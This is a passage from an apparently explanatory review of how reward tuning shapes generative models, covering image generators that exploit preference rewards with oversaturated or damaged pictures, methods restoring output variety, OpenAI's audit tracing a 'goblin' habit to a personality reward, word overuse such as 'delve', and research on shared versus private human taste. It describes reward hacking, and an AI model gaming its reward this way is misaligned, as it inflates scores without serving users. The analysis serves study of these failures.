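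In another experiment, the researchers trained DanceGRPO with its usual settings and replaced only the reward with the corrected one. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and GenEval from 0.522 to 0.641. The ordinary HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, only slightly above FLUX's original 0.310. An earlier checkpoint of ordinary DanceGRPO with the same HPS-v2.1 score might also have kept more variety, so comparing the two would show how much the correction itself contributed.

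### Artifacts under several rewards

If the glossy look came from HPS-v2.1, other rewards should produce other looks. Hong and colleagues tested this on Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate images. They tuned it separately on three rewards:

- HPS, which stands for human preference;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
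- ORM, a model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

They also tuned it on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The generator trained on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Generators trained on either of the other two rewards produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Training on each reward improved scores on the measures most like it and often worsened scores on others. These differences are strong evidence that the reward determines much of how a tuned generator's pictures look.

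All four versions also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head, so different rewards can evidently lead to the same kind of damage. In the 202 pairs, HPS scored the damaged picture higher about as often as the undamaged one, which suggests that it barely penalizes such errors. Training would then do little to remove them if they happened to accompany the bright colors that HPS does reward. Few people would dispute that an extra arm is an error, so a high score for such a picture clearly overstates its quality.

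Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together was more stable than training on either reward alone, but the images were still oversaturated and had artifacts. Scores from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an outside judge, show both the improvement and the remaining problem. The figures below are for the larger, seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
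|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive by GPT-4o's scores but less realistic. For the smaller, one-billion-parameter version, the same reward improved all three scores, including realism, which rose from 0.355 to 0.452. HPS may therefore be a useful reward for a weak generator but a poor one for a generator that already produces fairly good pictures.

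ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the researchers' remedy. It is an extra reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the question's wording using about 200 labeled pictures. ArtifactReward scored the undamaged picture higher in 80 percent of the 202 pairs.

Adding it raised realism but lowered the aesthetic score, which Hong and colleagues attribute to weaker saturation. If they are right, GPT-4o scores saturated color somewhat higher, as HPS does. People may also prefer saturated color, or the two models may share a bias. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

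### Methods that aim to restore variety

Several teams have tried to preserve an image generator's variety while tuning it to earn a higher reward. Their results help show whether variety collapses because only a narrow range of images earns a high reward or because the optimization itself concentrates the outputs. If variety can increase without lowering the reward, the training method is at least partly responsible for the collapse.

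*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, which changes training in three ways:

- For each prompt, it generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together, which leaves out pictures with unusual rewards.
- It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early steps of generation.
- It gives a bonus to pictures that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

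Keeping the most similar pictures is meant to slow the loss of variety by leaving out pictures with exceptional scores, which would pull the generator strongly toward themselves. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this preserved more variety at the same reward than keeping the least similar pictures. Adding the noise during training helped, but adding it only when generating pictures made no noticeable difference.

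*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the pictures for each prompt into clusters and gives a larger bonus to those in small clusters. If 24 pictures divide into clusters of 20 and 4, for example, each picture in the larger cluster gets a bonus of √(24/20), or about 1.1, before weighting, and each picture in the smaller one gets √(24/4), or about 2.4. The method also keeps the generator close to its reference model, but only in the first few steps of generation, because the researchers had found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 percent of the change in variety.

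Using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore, they increased the average DreamSim distance from 0.128 under Flow-GRPO to 0.152. PickScore rose slightly, from 0.881 to 0.884, and ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 1.365 to 1.401. The extra variety did not lower either score, so a narrow peak in PickScore cannot fully explain Flow-GRPO's uniform output.

That comparison leaves out the untuned generator, so it does not show how much of the original variety survived. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* includes the untuned generator and reruns DiverseGRPO under the same conditions, though a competitor's rerun may not show DiverseGRPO at its best. All the figures in the next table are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore, with the reward rescaled from 0 to 1.

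| Generator | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | PickScore, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.735 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.913 |

Both methods beat ordinary training on reward and variety, but neither recovers most of the lost variety. DRIFT recovers about a third of the lost DreamSim distance and a fifth of the lost Vendi score. Its training bonus is based on DreamSim, so the Vendi score is the fairer measure. DRIFT caps this bonus to limit the reward for noisy or badly drawn pictures.

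The quality column for DRIFT reports PickScore, the reward used in training. It shows that more variety did not reduce PickScore, but not that people like the pictures as much as before. DiverseGRPO has somewhat better support because reward models not used in training also scored its pictures slightly higher, though those models are still substitutes for human votes.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the pictures whose reward is least trustworthy. It calculates the share of the batch that each picture beats on the trained reward, then subtracts the average share that the picture beats under two other judges, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A picture that beats 95 percent of the batch on the trained reward but only 30 percent on average under the others would score 0.65. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of pictures with the highest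 scores. It also updates the reference model from time to time and gives above-average pictures more weight if they differ from their nearest neighbor.

The rewards in these experiments were GenEval and a test for legible text in the picture, neither of which measures taste. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval without a KL penalty raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Its score on HPSv3, a newer human-preference model, fell from 9.70 to 6.73, and its diversity fell from 21.84 to 15.6. With GARDO, the model reached the same GenEval score, but its HPSv3 score fell only to 9.27 and its diversity rose to 24.95. HPSv3 is a reasonably independent check because it was not used to train the model or select pictures.

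An ordinary KL penalty also worked well by these measures. With β at 0.01 and one change to the algorithm, diversity stayed at 21.73 and HPSv3 rose to 10.17, above the untuned generator's score. However, the GenEval score was lower, at 0.81, after the same number of steps.

GRPO normally subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Two pictures with scores of 0.310 and 0.311 then produce the same training signal as two with scores of 0.2 and 0.4, so a meaningless difference in reward can push the model strongly toward one picture. He and colleagues left out the division. On the text test, without a KL penalty, this raised diversity from 18.15 to 19.37 in an otherwise identical run. The reward was unchanged, so part of the collapse came from the division.

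Jena and colleagues restore variety without retraining the generator. Their method, annealed importance guidance, uses the untuned model for the early steps of generation and gradually shifts to the tuned model for the later ones. The early steps determine a picture's composition, and the later steps fill in the details. Users can choose how quickly the shift happens. With a KL penalty, each new value of β required another training run, which took 32 GPU-hours on H100s.

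They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, each tuned on PickScore or HPSv2 with DRaFT, and generated more than 149,600 pictures for each of the four combinations. In their user study, people found the pictures more varied, better in quality and closer to the prompt than those from DRaFT alone. This is evidence that the added variety did not make people like the pictures less, at least compared with those from the collapsed DRaFT-only generator.

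However, the method may be less effective at reducing a house style. It restores variation in pose and background, which the early steps determine, but surface texture probably depends more on the later steps, where the tuned model takes over. The images could therefore vary in composition but still share the same glossy texture.

### Damaged pictures and merely uniform ones

The collapsed generators fail in different ways. Some produce pictures with extra limbs, missing objects or the wrong lighting. People do not value these faults, so if the reward rises as the faults become more common, the generator is clearly exploiting it. The original Flow-GRPO run on HPS-v2.1 is an example of this kind of failure, because its pictures matched prompts less accurately and lacked the requested tone.

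Other generators produce attractive pictures that are too alike. Jena and colleagues show six pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn that Stable Diffusion XL made after tuning on PickScore. The pictures earn high scores but hardly differ in pose or background. Liu, Huang and their coauthors prompted a generator trained with Flow-GRPO for a cute young woman and got nearly the same face from the same angle each time, with no obvious loss of quality. Lemma 1 implies that an accurate reward could have led to either result.

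Oversaturated color is harder to classify as exploitation. Many people may like vivid pictures up to a point, so saturation is evidence of exploitation only where the reward keeps rising after people's approval has stopped rising. Finding that point would require votes on pictures that differ in saturation and little else, but the user studies described here compared whole generators, whose pictures differed in many ways.

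The sample of systems is also narrow. The researchers used open generators (FLUX, Janus-Pro and several versions of Stable Diffusion), and nearly all the rewards meant to represent taste came from the HPS and PickScore families. Chen and colleagues' two studies had 20 evaluators each, enough to reveal large differences between generators but too few to represent public taste. Several experiments deliberately left out the KL penalty. Liu, Huang and their coauthors did so because the penalty slowed the rise in quality too much for a useful comparison. A company's generator trained with a stronger penalty may show much milder effects.

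## Tracing a writing habit to its source in training

Usually only the developer of a commercial language model has the rewards, training data and intermediate versions needed to trace a habit to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) is a rare published example of such a search, written to explain why the company's models kept mentioning goblins.

### The goblin audit

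The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

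GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase a few months later, and this time the company looked at which conversations contained the words. Creature words were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added standing instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many "goblin" mentions as other responses.

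The concentration of mentions in the Nerdy personality suggested that something in that personality's training was responsible. OpenAI inferred that the cause was not a general internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. With a perfectly even spread, Nerdy would have accounted for about 2.5 percent of the mentions.

The concentration is strong evidence against any cause that affects all responses alike. It is weaker evidence that training caused the habit, because instructions to be playful might lead any model to mention goblins if its training text includes a lot of fantasy and gaming talk. The company says the Nerdy instructions partly explain the habit.

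The company next examined the rewards. During reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to the same task. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. The subject of the task doesn't explain the difference, because the responses compared were to the same task, and a question about a fantasy game would make goblins likely in all of them.

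This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. The company therefore tracked creature words in responses with and without the instructions during training. As the words became more common with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The instructions alone cannot explain this pattern, because the increase also occurred in responses generated without them.

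In this case, a reward that covered one setting apparently changed the model's manner in others. Such transfer is possible because the same network weights produce every response.

Reusing the model's responses as training data could then reinforce the habit. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, which developers often take from earlier models. The company searched the examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused, but found that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

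The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered such words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy option but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses were excluded. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning these animals or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

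### How far the goblin case generalizes

The audit shows that a reward meant to encourage a playful manner also favored a feature nobody meant to reward. The evidence that this reward caused the habit is good but indirect. Goblin mentions fell after the company retired Nerdy, but they would have fallen whether or not the reward was the cause, because Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of them. Training the same model twice, with and without the reward, would be a more decisive test. GPT-5.5 could not serve as this test because its training began before the company knew the cause.

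It is also unclear whether the reward favored goblins as such. Responses with goblins may have been more playful, and a reward that measured playfulness perfectly would then also have scored them higher. The company's description of the feedback loop fits this reading, since the loop begins with a reward for playful style and some of the rewarded examples contain the tic. Replacing "goblin" with another playful word in otherwise identical responses would show whether the word itself raised the score.

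For the same reason, the case is not a clear example of exploitation. Users who chose Nerdy may have enjoyed the goblins as much as the score implied, and the company says some people find them delightful and others find them annoying. The error is clearer in the responses to everyone else. Most users had not asked for a nerdy mentor, and no reward had measured whether they wanted one, but the responses they received picked up the same vocabulary.

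The goblins were also easier to trace than a habitual sentence rhythm or a preference for tidy endings. A program can count a rare word and compare responses with and without it, but these broader habits are harder to isolate, and several rewards may favor them slightly. Developers are also more likely to publish an investigation that finds a cause than one that finds nothing. The goblin case therefore shows that rewards can create verbal habits, but it doesn't establish how many of them come from rewards.

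The account comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they do not have the reward, the audited datasets or the usage records. The figure of 76.2 percent also does not measure how large the differences in score were.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Researchers without access to a company's rewards have to rely on external evidence. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) analyzed 26.7 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed and listed 50 words whose use had risen sharply between 2020 and 2024 with no obvious explanation. They excluded words such as "omicron", which had become common because of world events. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Of the 50 words, 21, including "delve" and "intricate", were also more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

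Juzek and Ward then looked for the cause. The 21 words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and two collections of scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model probably did not just copy their frequency from its training data. They also found no support for a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English because companies had hired raters in Africa. They tested this theory on a collection of regional varieties of English, but most of the samples contained only about a million words.

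Since nobody outside OpenAI could examine ChatGPT-3.5 directly, the researchers used two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The Base version had only the first phase of training, while the Chat version also had supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. The researchers measured each model's uncertainty about the next word in an abstract, where lower numbers meant the text was easier to predict.

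| Abstracts | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The Base version predicted the two kinds of abstract about equally well, but the Chat version predicted ChatGPT's better. The two versions share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from the later training. The comparison does not show which part of that training matters, or whether the 21 words or some other feature of ChatGPT's prose is responsible.

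Juzek and Ward also asked people to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The results were inconclusive, partly because of problems with the method, but participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. By 2024, many people associated the word with machine writing. The raters who helped train ChatGPT-3.5 did not, so the result does not show whether they liked the word.

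The same researchers ran a larger experiment for *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 and asked each version to continue them. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the Base version's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct version's. For "nuanced", the figures were 0.6 and 51.4, but the first represents only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had.

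To test whether people prefer such words, the researchers had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded every version that contained one of 21 notorious words, including "delve". They scored each remaining version, giving more weight to words with a larger increase between Base and Instruct. The experiment used 30 pairs of versions with similar length and content but very different scores.

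Companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, mostly in Africa. After removing inattentive participants and answers given too quickly, they had 4,039 choices. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.01), but the preference is very weak.

Preference tuning can amplify a weak preference, and the formula for the optimal generator gives a rough estimate of how much. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a score difference of about 0.096. With a β of 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of the favored version over the other by about 2.6. A 29-fold increase, such as that of "underscore", would require either a β slightly below 0.03 or, at a β of 0.1, raters who chose texts with the word about 58 percent of the time. The measured preference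 could therefore account for the overuse only if training amplified it strongly. A single word's effect on raters' choices is probably even smaller, because the pairs differed in many words.

The experiment supports the idea that human feedback contributes to the overuse of words in general, but it cannot explain "delve", which the researchers had removed. They also did not compare texts that differed only in these words, so the preferred abstracts may have had other qualities that tend to accompany them, such as a more formal tone.

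Juzek and Ward point out that a model's raters and users may expect different things, so a reward model that accurately predicts its raters' preferences could still lead to writing that many readers find irritating.

Llama Instruct also differs from Llama Base in its supervised fine-tuning. The researchers thought this was unlikely to cause the overused words because no earlier work had linked the two. Studies that measure variety after each stage of training suggest that developers should take supervised fine-tuning more seriously as a cause, at least of narrow writing in general.

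### Variety after each stage of training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the training stages. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then on a reward model, with a β of 0.05. They collected 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety in wording and in meaning. Tuning on the reward model greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. Variety across different posts fell much less, but the researchers still took that drop as evidence that such training can push a model toward one style whatever the input.

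They also tested the same reward model without using it to train the language model, by generating 16 summaries of each post and keeping the one that scored highest. Across posts, these summaries were at least as varied as those from supervised fine-tuning alone. The reward model's preferences therefore cannot fully explain the loss of variety. Part of it must come from the training method or from how strongly training optimized the score. Strength is a possible cause because choosing among 16 summaries cannot move the output very far from what the model already writes.

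The methods did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, based on whether summaries contradict or imply one another. There was also no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instructions, although longer responses may have distorted the measures. Kirk and colleagues could not use the KL penalty to restore variety. Raising its weight reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, although in theory a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its more varied starting point.

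More recent evidence suggests that the stage at which most variety disappears may depend on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developer publishes models from the intermediate stages of training. They used 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and averaged the distances between the responses' embeddings.

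Two of OLMo 3's training lines, Think and Instruct, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on pairs of responses, then reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

| Line of training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
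| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost 62 percent of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before training used any preference comparisons or rewards. The two later stages did not change the total loss. Someone who compared only the base and finished models would see the same loss and might wrongly attribute it to preference tuning.

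The example responses probably explain the difference. Those for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct also started from the version of Think that had already lost most of its variety, so its own supervised fine-tuning raised variety from 38 to 62 percent of the base model's level. DPO then removed much of that gain. The lines also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the range of sources alone caused the difference.

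Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers lacked variety because the model writes out its reasoning first. When they suppressed the reasoning, accuracy fell on difficult tasks, but the answers were generally no more varied. Stories were an exception and became slightly more varied.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers compared the variety of all responses with the variety of the correct ones. In one programming test, less than a tenth of the loss remained when only correct programs were counted, so most of it came from eliminating errors. In a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained among correct responses.

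Stories have no such check, so the researchers used a language model as the judge. On prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. The judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. RL-Zero was not rewarded for creative writing, so its result does not show that a learned judge of stories would preserve variety.

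The tuned models also used a more varied vocabulary in their stories, even as the content became more alike. On a measure of how many different word sequences a text contains, corrected for length, the base model scored 0.23 and Think scored 0.80.

### Narrowing without a reward peak

OLMo 3's training changed many things at once. Springer and colleagues isolated the role of the examples by training 2.5-billion-parameter models on short stories and changing only how varied the stories were. Each training set contained about 200,000 stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories. This fine-tuning used no reward, so a reward peak cannot explain the effect.

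In other experiments, models that imitated the examples more closely wrote less varied stories. Adding more examples also reduced variety. Both results would be expected if the examples are less varied than the text from the first phase of training, because a model that learns the examples better also learns their narrow range.

Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates choosing content from writing it up. In the first phase of training, each passage of text follows short tags that describe features such as its topic, setting and characters, so the model learns to produce a wide variety of tags. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to write a good response for given tags but, with a minor exception for formatting, does not adjust how it chooses them. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes some tags and then a story to match.

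For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, the average entropy of the story labels was 8.56 before supervised fine-tuning and 6.88 after it. Annotation-anchored training gave 8.30, which closes about 85 percent of the gap. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same, at 62.3 percent compared with 62.4 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The narrowing was therefore not necessary for learning to follow instructions. However, the tags describe content, so the method might still produce stories about many subjects in the same style.

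If imitation copies the range of its examples, it should also be able to correct a model whose answers vary too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this with human data in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Their collision ratio is the probability that two of a model's answers match, divided by the same probability for two people's answers. If two people from the same group agree 40 percent of the time and two answers from the model agree 80 percent of the time, the ratio is 2. The model is less varied than people when the ratio is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1.

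The researchers also proved that the two matching probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human and model distributions. If that divergence is 0.01, for example, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore produce output about as varied as theirs.

Researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10 percent of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. The fourth model began closest to the human level, but on one survey its ratio rose to 2.22 before falling back toward 1.

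In a second test, the models wrote computer programs, and the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. Two models were too uniform at first and two were too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on human solutions moved all four toward 1. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase or decrease variety, although these tests used multiple-choice answers and computer programs, which differ greatly from literary prose.

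These results make the source of the examples important. In the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, people wrote the examples, whereas the examples for OLMo 3's Think line came from models that had already been tuned. Imitation can pass on a style that a reward model created in an earlier system. A model may therefore lose variety in a training stage that uses no reward, yet get its style from the reward used to train another model. This would give a house style a common origin, and the earlier system may have exploited its reward.

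Reusing a model's outputs in training can also make its later outputs less varied, even when no judge favors the style that becomes dominant. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied a method in which a model learns from itself. The model answers a question several times, and a program checks which answers are correct. A copy of the model is then shown one correct answer, and training moves the original model's word probabilities toward those of the copy.

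The check treats all correct answers equally, but the copy does not. It gives a higher probability to answers that resemble the demonstration, and a common type of answer is more likely to supply the demonstration in the first place. For two correct answers, A and B, the researchers derive the optimal odds as

p*(A) / p*(B) = [ p_ref(A) / p_ref(B) ] × e^((m(A) − m(B))/(1 + β))

Here m is the average increase in the log probability of an answer when the model is given a demonstration. Suppose A starts out twice as common as B, and demonstrations typically triple A's probability but raise B's by only 50%. With β at zero, A becomes four times as common as B. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, two equally rewarded answers would keep their original odds at the optimum.

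On multiple-choice science questions, the instruction-following version of OLMo 3 answered 69.1 percent correctly on a single attempt after self-distillation and 62.0 percent after GRPO. With 16 attempts, at least one answer was correct for 75.5 percent of questions after self-distillation and 84.0 percent after GRPO. The self-distilled model evidently repeated itself more. Part of GRPO's advantage with 16 attempts may come from varied guessing, since 16 guesses will often include the right option.

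A separate task measured variety more directly. The model had to find a path through a diagram with several valid routes, each passing through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. The model trained with self-distillation used the fewest categories. Low variety remained a problem when Nicolicioiu and colleagues supplied more varied demonstrations from other models.

Neither task involves prose, but the mechanism could also affect how often a model uses a word such as "goblin". Once the word is common in a model's output, training on that output may keep it common or make it more so, even after the developer removes the reward that first encouraged it. The same could happen to a phrase that was common at the start by chance, even if no reward ever favored it.

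A finished model's narrower writing, compared with its base model's, is therefore weak evidence of a reward peak, because narrow examples or recycled outputs could also cause it. The goblin audit is more informative because it identified a particular feature, found a reward that favored it on the same tasks, and tracked its frequency during training.

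## Studies of human taste: how far people agree

If most people like the same things, a generator that learns to please people should converge on those things, even without a flaw in the reward model.

The glossy look that critics complain about resembles what psychologists have found people like. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) reviews experiments in which Western observers preferred relatively saturated colors, people in different cultures preferred curves to angles, and viewers liked dots placed at the center of a frame. Later work found a similar bias toward the center in photographic composition. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) lists smooth skin, youth and averageness among the features behind common standards of facial beauty. A generator could therefore come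 to make vivid, centered pictures of smooth-skinned young people by accurately learning what people really prefer.

Average taste is also very stable. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* randomly split beauty ratings of a standard set of images into two halves 1,000 times. The images' average ratings in the two halves had a correlation of 0.976. A reward model that learned the averages from one half would predict those from the other almost perfectly, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that an average over many people reflects a general tendency.

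In the same data, however, the ratings of two individual participants correlated at only about 0.40.

### Why reliable averages can hide disagreement

Many psychologists had read reliable averages as proof that people agree about beauty. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, explains why this is a mistake. If the ratings of two judges correlate at r on average, then the average ratings of two separate groups of n judges should correlate at about

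n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 80 judges and an average correlation (r) of only 0.10 between pairs of judges, the reliability of their average ratings is 0.90. It is this high because the group is large, even though any two judges hardly agree.

Low agreement between two people can understate how much of their taste they share, because people are not perfectly consistent. If each of two judges gives ratings that correlate at 0.40 with their own ratings a week later, 0.40 is also the highest correlation one could expect between the two judges. A correlation that high would mean that they share all the stable part of their taste.

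Hönekopp therefore had every judge rate every face twice, a week apart, on a seven-point scale. With repeated ratings one can divide the variance into parts. Shared taste is the variance between faces that all judges see in the same way. Private taste is the variance that comes from a particular judge's repeatable reaction to a particular face. For example, if Anne gives Mary a 7 both times and the average judge gives her a 5, the difference belongs to Anne's private taste. The rest is mostly inconsistency. Hönekopp's index is

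private share = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

Some judges also rate every face lower than other judges do. They may like the faces less or only use the scale differently, so Hönekopp calculated a second version of the index that counts such differences as private taste.

| Faces | Judges | Private share | Private share if general severity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white adults | 31 white adults | 49% | 57% |
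| 60 Asian, Black and white adults | 31 Asian, Black and white adults | 56% | 65% |
| 54 white adults | 100 students | 44% | 57% |

Private and shared taste were about equally strong in all three experiments. In the second, at least one judge ranked the face with the highest average rating first, while another ranked it thirtieth out of 60.

The balance between private and shared taste depended heavily on how much the faces differed in average attractiveness. When Hönekopp reanalyzed only the middle half of the faces, private taste made up 84 percent of the stable variance, compared with 35 percent among the most and least attractive faces together. Private variance was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.64 and 0.68, but shared variance rose from 0.13 to 1.26.

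Pairs of generated pictures probably vary in a similar way. If one picture shows a hand with six fingers and the other a hand with five, nearly everyone will agree on which is better. When both pictures are competent and differ mainly in style, they resemble the faces in the middle group, and private taste should matter more. High agreement among people rating an early, unreliable generator therefore doesn't show that people will agree about the styles of a good one.

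### From faces to artworks

Leder and colleagues used Hönekopp's method to compare faces with abstract art. They asked 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. About half the women judged by their own taste. For them, private taste accounted for 74 percent of the stable variance for artworks and 36 percent for faces. These figures rise to 79 and 44 percent if a rater's general severity is counted as part of private taste.

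The other women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who used their own taste at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for artworks. People seem to have a clearer idea of the common standard for faces than for abstract art. Wu and colleagues asked their raters to weigh both universal and personal appeal, so some of the choices may reflect uncertain guesses about what other people like.

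Other kinds of picture mostly fall between these two. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces, landscapes, building interiors and exteriors, and artworks. People agreed more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and art, although each person was about equally consistent in every category. According to *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), participants could also press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen, and agreement followed the same order in this task.

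The correlations in the middle column below come from *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, and the percentages in the last column come from Chamberlain.

| Pictures | One viewer and the average of the others | Agreement between viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 66% |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 29% |
| Architecture | 0.38–0.40 | 12% |
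| Artworks | 0.31 | 8% |

The middle column is higher because averaging the other viewers cancels out their individual quirks. With a large group, the correlation between one person and the average is about the square root of the correlation between two people. The square root of 0.08 is 0.28, for example, so the two columns are fairly consistent.

People agree much more about some human-made objects than about art, so they may also agree more about styles, even though a style is a human choice about how to depict something. In *On the beauty of vases*, the correlation between one participant and the average of the others was 0.64, and the researchers conclude that taste in form is less individual than taste in content or artworks. Gloss and soft light may be closer to the shape of a vase than to the meaning of a painting. People also disagree about some natural stimuli. *Appreciation of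 singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports strongly individual preferences by every measure of agreement.

Studies of paintings cannot settle the matter, because paintings differ in subject as well as style, and the viewer's relation to the subject can matter too. In *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023) had 33 people rate 148 artworks from several continents and periods for how much each moved them and how much it related to their own lives. Shared taste explained 19 percent of the repeatable variance in how moving people found the artworks. Personal relevance explained about 28 percent of the total variance, and a set of image features explained about 8 percent.

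Vessel and colleagues point out that the extent of shared taste limits how accurately a viewer's taste can be predicted from the picture alone. Such a prediction is the same for every viewer, so it cannot explain differences between them. The same limit applies to a reward model whose only inputs are the picture and the prompt, except where the prompt reveals something about the user.

### Average and familiar forms

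People often like typical examples of a category, which is another reason to expect convergence. Chamberlain reports that symmetry and averageness, meaning closeness to the average of many faces, consistently predict attractiveness. In research on simple shapes, preferences clustered around prototypical geometric figures. One explanation is fluency, the idea that people enjoy regular or typical forms because the eye and brain process them more easily. Another is mere exposure, the idea that people come to like what they have seen often.

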